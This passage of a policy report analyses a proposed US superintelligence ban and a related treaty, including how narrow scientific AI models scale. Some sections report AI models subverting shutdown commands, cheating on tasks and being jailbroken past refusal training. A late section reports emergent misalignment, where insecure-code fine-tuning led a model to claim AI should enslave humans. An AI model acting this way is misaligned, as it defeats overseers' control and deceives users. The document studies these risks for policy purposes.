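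Limits on research would also prolong the lead that grandfathering gives companies that trained large models before the treaty, because new models under the cap would improve more slowly.

### Do today's models already meet the definition?

The Sanders-Casar bill's pause on advanced AI would stop developers from modifying existing models or releasing new ones, but models already on sale could stay on sale. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no such exception. According to Tom's Guide, it would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system. A company that offers a model to customers is deploying it, so the ban would probably cover any model that met the definition, even one released before the ban took effect.

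Under the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, the ban could cover models already in use, because a system needed only to match people across "a broad range" of domains, and the summary didn't specify which people. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the leading chatbots of late 2026 very plausibly qualify, since they draft contracts, translate between dozens of languages and write working software, and few people can do all of that. If the standard is a competent professional in each field, the answer would depend on how many fields make a broad range. The models would match the best specialists in fewer fields, and a court might reasonably decide that they fell short of that standard.

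Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Scher and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. If Brockman meant AGI in this sense, the product he described would match people across a broad range of domains, and so would have been banned under the bill summary published that day.

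Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, despite the score of 99.9%. But a model with obvious gaps could fall short of AGI and still be illegal under the summary, because AGI usually means competence in almost every area, while the summary required only a broad range.

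Sanders probably didn't intend this. In a post that Axios quotes, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. A judge might take that into account, but a company's lawyers could not count on it when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison.

The bill that the sponsors introduced later in September is much less likely to cover existing models, because matching human abilities is no longer enough for a system to count as superintelligence. Its definition, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it, also drops the reference to systems that somebody could easily modify. It still covers AI able to overthrow the federal government, but no longer mentions "undermining" it, a word that might have applied to a model that was only good at hacking government websites.

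*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks. Counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. Suppose an official lists ten domains. Four of them, including law and programming, contain 100 tasks each, and the other six contain 30 each. A model that beats people at every task in the first four domains and at none in the rest would win in 4 of 10 domains but 400 of 580 tasks, or 69%. The ban would cover it if officials counted tasks, but not if they counted domains. Congress could resolve this ambiguity by choosing one count and having the new department publish the list of domains or tasks.

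A current model could also become illegal under the bill's rules on precursors. Roll Call lists a system's ability to modify its own functions among the banned characteristics, whereas Stan describes it as a warning sign. If a model already in daily use showed this ability, it would be illegal by Roll Call's account but might only attract an inspector's attention by Stan's.

### Removing an ability, or destroying the model

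Under the 3 September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. But a language model has no separate part for hacking that could be taken out. Its ability to hack is spread across billions of weights along with everything else it can do, and Scher and colleagues note that even specialists largely don't understand how these weights work.

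A developer could retrain the model to refuse certain requests or try to remove the underlying knowledge. It could also leave the weights unchanged and put filters around the model or take away its tools. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a system disconnected from the internet, which would remove much of its power to attack other computers but leave its knowledge intact. Training a model to refuse also leaves the ability in place, and Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily write requests that get around such training.

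Removing dangerous abilities more thoroughly could also remove useful ones. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's network can help the hospital repair it, so removing the ability to find weaknesses would probably make it less helpful with repairs. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Much of the skill this requires is ordinary programming, which many people now use these models for. Subverting a shutdown command takes little more than basic computer skills, so developers would have to aim for a model that doesn't try to. They cannot yet guarantee this. Scher and colleagues note that developers have not even stopped current models from cheating on tasks.

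The pause also creates a timing problem, because it forbids fine-tuning until the department is running. If a company discovered before then that its chatbot could help people break into banks, it could add a filter or withdraw the chatbot, but retraining it appears to be illegal, and no working department could supervise an exception. The bill should allow urgent safety repairs from the first day. Under the treaty, the same company could make a small repair without asking anyone, and a larger one with approval.

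Removal orders would work best on models that only their developers hold. OpenAI could change ChatGPT for all its users in an afternoon, but a developer can't change the copies of an open model on other people's computers. The bill's pause would not cover gpt-oss-120B or DeepSeek-R1, since both took less than 10²⁵ operations to train.

Under the sponsors' summaries, only superintelligence would have to be destroyed. Destroying a model that one company holds would mean deleting its weights and every backup or earlier version from which somebody could rebuild them. Deleting the files would be easy, but it would be hard to prove that no copy survived. Businesses that had built the model into their products would need a replacement, and the summaries don't include a transition period.

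Existing models could also be shut down because of their owner's other projects. According to MeriTalk, the bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide adds that the government could seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation. If a company secretly trained a forbidden system, the penalty could take its lawful chatbot offline too, unless a court or the department found somebody else to run it.

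## How much of AI's benefit could narrow systems deliver without general ones?

The benefit lost by freezing or withdrawing general models depends on how much good narrow systems can do without them. Supporters of a ban tend to think narrow systems can deliver most of AI's benefit, as Hardin's promise of problem-solving tools suggests. The companies that sell general models put their hopes in those models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 about a biological discovery by the company's model, Claude, and predicted "profound progress in the near future" on diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

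Some benefits need a general model much more than others. A narrow tool may do the whole job. A general model may operate narrow tools that a specialist could otherwise operate, which saves time and training. Or a general model may do something that no narrow tool can. Asking what people could still do without the general model helps tell these cases apart.

### Where a narrow tool is enough

Determining a protein's three-dimensional shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold's typical error in a blind international test of computer predictions the year before was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised body of data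 that scientists had collected over decades. Narrow systems do best where the question stays the same and many reliable past answers exist.

Weather forecasting has both. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, learned from about four decades of weather records and forecasts the next ten days in under a minute on a single chip. In a 2023 *Science* paper, its developers compared it with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them.

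In medicine, some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening in which AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the images for reading by one or two radiologists. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was the same, with 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

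The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer, an oncology news site, presents this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers claim only that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure. That is still a good result for hospitals, which could screen about as well or better with a little over half the reading work.

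Drugs take much longer to prove. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer used one specialist AI platform to choose the target protein and another to design the molecule, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that the company finished early discovery in 18 months and tested only 78 molecules. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. With so few patients spread over several doses, chance could account for part of that gap. The first patient in a larger, year-long trial received the drug in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go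 well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to patients. In Takeda's trial of 606 people, more than 35% of those taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for a rival pill, deucravacitinib, as ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head* reports. The American drug regulator, the FDA, should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

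Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. But today's chatbots clearly played no part in its discovery. Nimbus agreed to sell the drug to Takeda in December 2022, after a successful mid-stage trial, according to BioPharma Dive. ChatGPT had come out only weeks earlier.

### Where a general model runs the narrow tools

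Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so drug researchers often start by looking for a molecule that binds to their target. Specialist models can design small proteins that do this and rank the candidates, but experts usually spend days or weeks running the models and passing results between them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving that job to two Claude models. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran publicly available design and structure-prediction models, revised the candidates over several rounds and selected the final designs. Two outside companies then made and tested them.

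Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its designs worked, depending on the model and set-up. Anthropic compares this with a typical rate of 10 to 15%, which comes from a public database of other teams' work on other targets. The protein RBX1 allows a fairer comparison because contestants in an open competition had also tried to bind it. Claude's success rate was 40%, against 3.7% for the contestants. None of its 90 designs for another target, a smooth bacterial protein, demonstrably worked. The figures are Anthropic's own, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* points out, though the outside testing makes them more credible than most company claims.

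Without Claude, the specialist models would still design proteins, but laboratories would need experts to run them and might get fewer working designs from each batch. Ordinary software could probably make up part of the loss. Anthropic gave Claude about 30,000 tokens (some 20,000 words) of instructions on protein design, and an engineer could turn much of that into a program that runs the same models in a fixed order. The program would work less well on difficult targets.

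Limits on chips could matter more here than the wording of an exception. Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 hours of H100 time for each 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running at once. The treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 16 chips outside a monitored facility, and 16 chips would need more than a month to do the same work.

Anthropic's second experiment, in chemistry, came closer to comparing a general model with specialist software. The company gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's instruments for one routine sample, with a two-sentence request and none of the manufacturer's software. Claude measured the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed the same follow-up test that the laboratory had independently carried out. It first reported that four signals had vanished in that test, when only two had, but it corrected the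 mistake itself.

Claude, the general model, matched the specialist method on accuracy, but one sample is little evidence of how often it would fail. It was not clearly faster either. Claude took 23 minutes to confirm the compound's structure, while the laboratory recorded about two minutes of hands-on work for a spectrum of that kind. The laboratory's written report took four days, mostly because other work came in between. So Claude's main advantage was that nobody had to find time for the job. A specialist program that ran automatically and produced a standard report might do nearly as well.

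Scientists increasingly use general models in this way. According to Anthropic, Stanford's Biomni project gives a single general agent access to hundreds of biomedical tools and data sets. Anthropic's product Claude Science connects to more than 60 scientific databases, according to R&D World. When Anthropic announced partnerships with two research institutes, its representative praised AlphaFold but told Fortune (2026) that the company was after something different, "embedding AI into their daily work". That benefit doesn't require the general model to keep improving. A frozen model that can operate today's protein tools could probably operate better ones next year, as long as their developers kept the controls similar.

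### What general models have done that no tool had

The case for general models is strongest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released or named. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American.

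Some of the results are very important if they hold up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, and an answer to an algebra question from the 1940s. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said the collection contains solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but has not endorsed the proofs.

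Checking has only begun. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and the rest depend on human readers. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even a correct Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or worth having. Some of the 719 remaining manuscripts will probably fail expert review, but the case for general models doesn't depend on all of them being right. A few dozen correct solutions to old problems would be more than any specialist system is known to have produced.

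A mathematics-only system might eventually do as well as a general one, since the definition of narrow AI sets no limit on how good a system can be in its own field. So far, general models have done better. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model, which the company said it had not trained specially for the contest, scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. DeepMind's specialist system AlphaProof, with a companion program for geometry, had scored 28 on the 2024 paper. The problems were different, and OpenAI arranged its own grading, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide. AlphaProof also relied partly on general AI, because DeepMind had used a general language model to translate its practice problems into formal language.

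The biological discovery that Amodei described to the Security Council is a weaker example. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They narrowed more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme down to 20 candidates, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern beside one of the genes. Human scientists then ran the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

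Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research had reached "essentially the same finding". His group had studied the system for four years and had shared its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told reporters he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken the work. He thinks it is more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company's account suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point in a blog post that Scripps News quotes, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

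If Mestre is right about the overlap, people had already found the system without using a large group of AI agents. At best, Claude did in a day what had taken a small group years, which saves valuable time but isn't something only a general model could do. If his unpublished work somehow reached the model, even the time saved is in doubt. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and brain imaging at King's College London, sees a real change in Claude having to judge for itself what was interesting. A conventional program can find repeated DNA, but someone must first decide that repeats near this enzyme are worth looking for.

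### How much a carve-out would keep

The table sorts these benefits by what people would lose if they had only narrow systems.

| Benefit | Loss without general models | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures and weather forecasts | None | Little |
| Mammogram reading | None | Unclear whether AI reduces interval cancers |
| Rentosertib and zasocitinib | None | One small trial for rentosertib; disputed AI label for zasocitinib |
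| Protein binder design | Speed, and perhaps some quality | Company's own figures, loose comparison |
| Routine chemical analysis | Convenience | One sample |
| Search for new enzyme systems | Speed, and perhaps some insight | Disputed originality, unknown function |
| Open problems in mathematics | Most of the recent gains | More than half of the main results lack a computer check |
| Everyday writing, programming and tutoring | Most of it | Hard to put a value on |

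The advocates have a strong case in medicine, at least for treatments and tests that have reached patients. Trials support the mammography software and the two drugs, and none of them needed a general model. Their case is much weaker for everyday use. A narrow translator or spellchecker can replace a chatbot for a single task, but people use chatbots partly because one system handles all their tasks. The promised education tools are especially hard to deliver with narrow AI, since a pupil's questions about a history essay can lead to economics, grammar or meteorology.

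The medical evidence is also biased towards narrow systems, because trials take years. Research on the drugs now in late trials began before general models were any good at biology, so the drugs' success can't show what general models would have contributed. A drug that Claude helped to design in 2026 probably wouldn't have late-stage results before the 2030s.

Critics of a ban could fairly reply that it would prevent those future drugs from being developed, so no one could count them. The size of that loss depends on which part of drug development a general model improves. Faster design alone would help only a little, because rentosertib's early discovery took 18 months, while its final trial and approval will take at least twice as long. Anthropic concedes that many of the delays come from policy and operations and that finding a good binder is only the first step.

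Better odds of success in trials would matter far more. AIAIAI.FYI cites FDA figures showing that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three. Doubling the pass rate in the second phase, where many drugs turn out not to work, would double the number that succeed. To do that, researchers would have to understand diseases better by combining evidence from genetics, chemistry and patients' records. General models might be much better at this than narrow ones, but none of the results so far show it, and Insilico is trying to do it with narrow AI, using a specialist platform for choosing drug targets.

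The size of the loss also depends on whether a ban withdraws existing models or only freezes them. Under a freeze, researchers could keep using the Claude models that ran the protein tools. They could also keep using Muse Spark, the Meta chatbot that, by the company's account, helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not released its mathematics model. If the model's training passed the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, as it very probably did, the pause would keep it from the public until the new department was running and had approved it. Mathematicians could still check the manuscripts in the meantime.

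## Do models built for one scientific field stay narrow as they grow?

If a ban exempts narrow AI, scientists will keep making narrow models larger, so the exception depends on those models staying narrow. GPT-4 turned out to have abilities its makers hadn't planned, and a protein model with a hundred billion weights might too.

Whether a scientific model stays narrow as it grows depends largely on its starting point. Some developers train a model from scratch on data from one field, such as protein sequences. Others take a general language model and fine-tune it on, say, chemistry problems. A drug company might use both and call both "AI for drug discovery", even though the fine-tuned model is still based on a general one.

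### How a model learns from proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists give each of the 20 common kinds a letter, so they can write a protein as a string, often a few hundred letters long. To train a protein language model, developers typically hide some of the letters and adjust the model's weights until it predicts them well. This teaches the model some biology because mutations that ruin a protein tend to die out, so the surviving sequences reflect which changes a protein can undergo without losing its function.

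*ESM3* describes a model of the same name that EvolutionaryScale trained on an extended version of this exercise. The model learns from each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. The company translated all three into strings of symbols and hid parts of each. Laboratories have measured relatively few structures and functions, so the company added hundreds of millions of computer-predicted ones. A scientist can supply part of a structure, a stretch of sequence or a keyword for a function, and ESM3 fills in the rest.

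Genome models learn from DNA, which has only four letters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as chatbot makers train a model to predict the next word. They used 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The model can take in a million letters at once.

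### What more scale has bought

Larger versions of ESM3 are better at designing proteins. One of EvolutionaryScale's tests specifies the positions of a few amino acids that lie far apart along the chain but close together once the protein folds, and the model has to design a protein that fits. Larger models solved harder cases. The company also used ESM3 to design a protein that glows green, as some jellyfish proteins do. It tested two batches of 96 candidates in the laboratory, and the best was about as bright as natural ones, although it differed from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 positions.

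Evo 2 shows a similar gain. Brixi and colleagues gave the model the opening of a small bacterium's genome and had it generate the rest, about 600,000 letters. Nearly 70% of the resulting genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Evo 1. Evo 2 took about 180 times as much computation to train, but it also learned from a much wider range of organisms, so the gain can't be attributed to scale alone. The comparison relied on software and did not test whether the genomes would work in a cell.

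On other tasks, extra size has stopped helping. Biologists often want to know how well a protein will work after a mutation, and they can test a model by comparing its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. The researcher's blog post *protein lms* (2026), summarising an analysis by Pascal Notin, reports that accuracy levels off at about one billion weights and declines after five billion. Much simpler methods that combine a protein's structure with the sequences of its relatives beat the largest models, and Evo 2 ranks near the bottom. Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 competitive at this task, but they compared it with protein models that also predict a sequence letter by letter, which are easier to beat.

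*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Protein language models estimate how probable a sequence is, and biologists use that estimate as a stand-in for fitness, or how well the protein works. Model size, the choice of training data and chance can all pull the estimate away from real fitness. A bigger model can therefore get better at its training task but worse at predicting fitness.

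The evidence is mixed. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) used models from the ESM-2 family, ESM3's predecessor, to search for improved proteins. On most tasks, results improved roughly with size up to 15 billion weights. But a model with only 35 million weights, fine-tuned on relatives of the target protein, usually did better than the largest one. Similarly, *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) describes a 35-million-weight model that came close to much larger ones at the basic task of predicting letters.

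Laboratory measurements seem to improve fitness predictions more than additional sequences do. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested 14 models trained on yearly snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy improved over the whole period but fell between 2018 and 2021, while the database gained a billion sequences. In the best year, the average correlation with laboratory results was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers also used laboratory results for 10% of the mutations, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675.

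This is fairly good news for a carve-out. A biologist who wants better predictions of mutations often gains more from a month of experiments than from a bigger training run, and experiments don't make a model more general. But size still helps in protein and genome design, and developers are still building large models there. They are also finding ways to use more computation after training. The latest ESM models, which the research organisation Biohub released in 2026, include a structure predictor whose design makes it easier to use extra computation on each prediction, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026).

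### Has any of them learned something outside biology?

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a yes. Chatbots can pick up a new rule from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Many researchers had attributed this ability to special features of human language. Breslow and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on DNA could do it too.

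The researchers tested Evo 2 on 100 rules they had written, each of which turns one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, for instance by flipping every digit. They replaced the 0s and 1s with randomly chosen DNA letters, gave Evo 2 up to 128 solved examples and asked for the answer to a new string. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% right. Always guessing the most common answer did much worse, and so did Evo 2 with only one example, which suggests that it was learning the rules from the prompt.

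Qwen3-14B, a text model trained with roughly as much computation as Evo 2, got almost 35% on the same puzzles with digits in place of DNA letters. The comparison favors Evo 2, because its training data is full of long strings made from the same few letters and Qwen's is not. When the researchers wrote the puzzles with ordinary 0s and 1s, Qwen's scores rose sharply, because its training data had included such strings. They call their result an existence proof and don't claim that Evo 2 is the better learner.

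This finding matters because Evo 2 acquired a general-looking ability that nobody trained it for. Breslow and colleagues suggest looking for the same ability in models of chess, the climate and computer logs. But the ability is weak. Even with 128 examples, which cover half of the 256 possible strings, Evo 2 got most answers wrong. When the rule was simply to copy the string unchanged, it succeeded five times out of eight. The version with 40 billion weights did about as well as the one with 7 billion, so there is little sign that the ability would keep growing with size.

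Other tests show how closely these models depend on biology. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) scrambled the protein alphabet, so that each letter stood for a different amino acid. The patterns within the sequences stayed the same, and an older statistical method did exactly as well as before. On the small protein ubiquitin, an ESM-2 model's precision at predicting which amino acids touch each other fell from 0.737 to 0.053. Larger ESM-2 models did no better, except when the scrambling only swapped chemically similar amino acids, which suggests that growth made them more specialised. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) reports a similar weakness in genome models, which predict the effects of mutations poorly in artificial DNA unlike anything in nature.

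### Why a size limit catches them anyway

Several existing biology models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is the cap in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table shows how the treaty would treat five biology models if a laboratory trained them after it took effect. The developers published the training compute for ESM3 and the larger Evo 2. The other figures are estimates based on the usual six FLOP per weight per token, where a token in these models is one letter.

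| Model | Training data | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | 2.4 trillion DNA letters | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ProGen3, 46 billion weights | 1.5 trillion amino-acid letters | At most 4.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion weights | 2.78 billion proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |
| EDEN, 28 billion weights | 9.7 trillion DNA letters | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |
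| Evo 2, 40 billion weights | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports the ESM3 total. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* gives the size of ProGen3, and *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* gives the size of EDEN. The ProGen3 figure is an upper bound because the model uses only some of its weights for each letter of a protein sequence.

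ESM3 was 7% over the cap, so EvolutionaryScale could have cut the training run by a fifteenth and ended up with nearly the same model. The run for the larger Evo 2 would have had to shrink by more than half. Evo 2's 7-billion-weight version, which took less than a twentieth of the computation, gives an idea of what would have been lost. Brixi and colleagues found the larger model more sensitive to damage in some small regulatory RNAs and better at predicting how quickly the RNA copies of genes break down. Losing these improvements would matter to geneticists but wouldn't end the field.

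An exception might restore them, but Evo 2 doesn't fit neatly into the treaty's examples. It can predict which variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful, which sounds like "medical technology", but it can also generate bacterial genomes. The treaty's Director-General would have to decide that the whole project was safe, and might worry more about biological risk than about superintelligence. Evo 2's new network design, StripedHyena 2, would also have had to be on the treaty's list of approved techniques.

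Under the Sanders-Casar bill, these models would fall well below the 10²⁵ threshold. The treaty's lower cap makes more sense for text models than for DNA models, because computation is a rough guide to general ability in text models but not in DNA models. A drafter could keep the strict cap for models trained on human language or computer code and set a higher one for models trained only on other kinds of data.

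### Scientific models with a chatbot underneath

Google built TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, by fine-tuning its general language model Gemma 2 on a large collection of drug-research data. TxGemma can predict, for example, whether a molecule is likely to be toxic. Google made one version that only makes predictions and another that can also discuss them with users.

Google's 2025 paper on TxGemma, a version of Gemma 2 specialised for drug research, reports a test of how much general knowledge the model kept. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law, history and physics, on which guessing would score 25%. The largest conversational TxGemma scored about 74%, against about 75% for the Gemma 2 model it came from. The prediction-only version scored about 54%. Specialising the model eroded its general knowledge, but even the prediction-only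 version kept a good deal of it, and the conversational version was still a general chatbot.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, instead built ether0 from Mistral Small, a general language model with 24 billion weights, using reinforcement learning on about 640,000 chemistry problems of 375 kinds. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) reports that ether0 reasons in ordinary English and then gives its answer as a molecule. This training rewarded only chemistry, so some of the model's other skills have probably faded. But it could not reason through a problem in English if nothing of the general model remained.

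C2S-Scale, from Yale and Google, goes further in turning biology into text. Its developers list the names of a cell's most active genes in order of activity, so that a language model can read the cell like a sentence. Like TxGemma, the largest version is built on Gemma 2. It predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make certain tumour cells more visible to the immune system, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction.

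The amount of computation used in training doesn't distinguish these models from Evo 2, which can only continue a string of DNA. Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 can discuss contract law, yet training it on 13 trillion tokens of text took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Evo 2 took.

The treaty would be stricter with Evo 2, the narrower model, than with C2S-Scale. C2S-Scale is built on Gemma 2, which already exists, so the treaty would count only the further training. Its developers report a training set of over a billion tokens. One pass through a billion tokens with 27 billion weights takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 60 times less than the level at which the treaty requires approval. A laboratory could therefore turn a general model into a cell-biology assistant without telling anyone, while a laboratory training the smaller Evo 2 from scratch would need inspectors on site.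 Scher and colleagues would reply that the general model already existed, so fine-tuning adds little danger. That is true, but it also means that a fine-tuned model's scientific label is a poor guide to what the model can do.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer could try to make a model narrower by removing data before training. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data, because they did not want to help anyone design a dangerous virus. This worked in their tests. Evo 2's predictions for proteins from human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and its attempts to generate such proteins were effectively random. They warn that further training on a specific task might undo the protection. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found data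 filtering or other safeguards in fewer than 3% of the biology models it tracks, though the most capable models tend to have more.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the same idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The filtering also remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material, while safeguards added after training failed much sooner.

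Filtering may work even better on larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models had only as much medical knowledge as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

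These results are more encouraging for anyone who wants a general model without one dangerous subject than for someone who wants a narrow model. A chatbot with virology removed can still write software, plan a project and argue about politics. To get a narrow chemistry model this way, a developer would have to remove nearly everything except chemistry, including most of the ordinary English that makes a language model useful to chemists.

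Filtering also removes knowledge more reliably than the ability to learn. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore recover some of what its developers took out.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers who fine-tune a general model for one job usually expect to change only how it does that job. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effects can spread much further. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected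 set of these questions contained malicious advice or claims such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not show the problem, so the code alone was not the cause. A plausible explanation is that the first set of examples taught the model to act like someone who deceives people, which affected everything else it did.

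Medical data can have the same effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice and found broad misbehaviour in up to 40% of answers. That should worry a regulator considering an exception for medical chatbots, because low-quality training data could affect much more than the medical answers. Most developers of scientific models use sound data, though, so the studies give no reason to expect TxGemma or ether0 to behave this way.

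The more important lesson for a carve-out is that checking what a model was fine-tuned on, and testing it in that subject, may not reveal how its behavior has changed. The developer of the insecure-code model could truthfully have told an inspector that all the new training was about programming, and tests of its programming would have missed the worst of the change. Evo 2 could not fail in this way, because it can only output DNA letters.

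### What makes drift more or less likely

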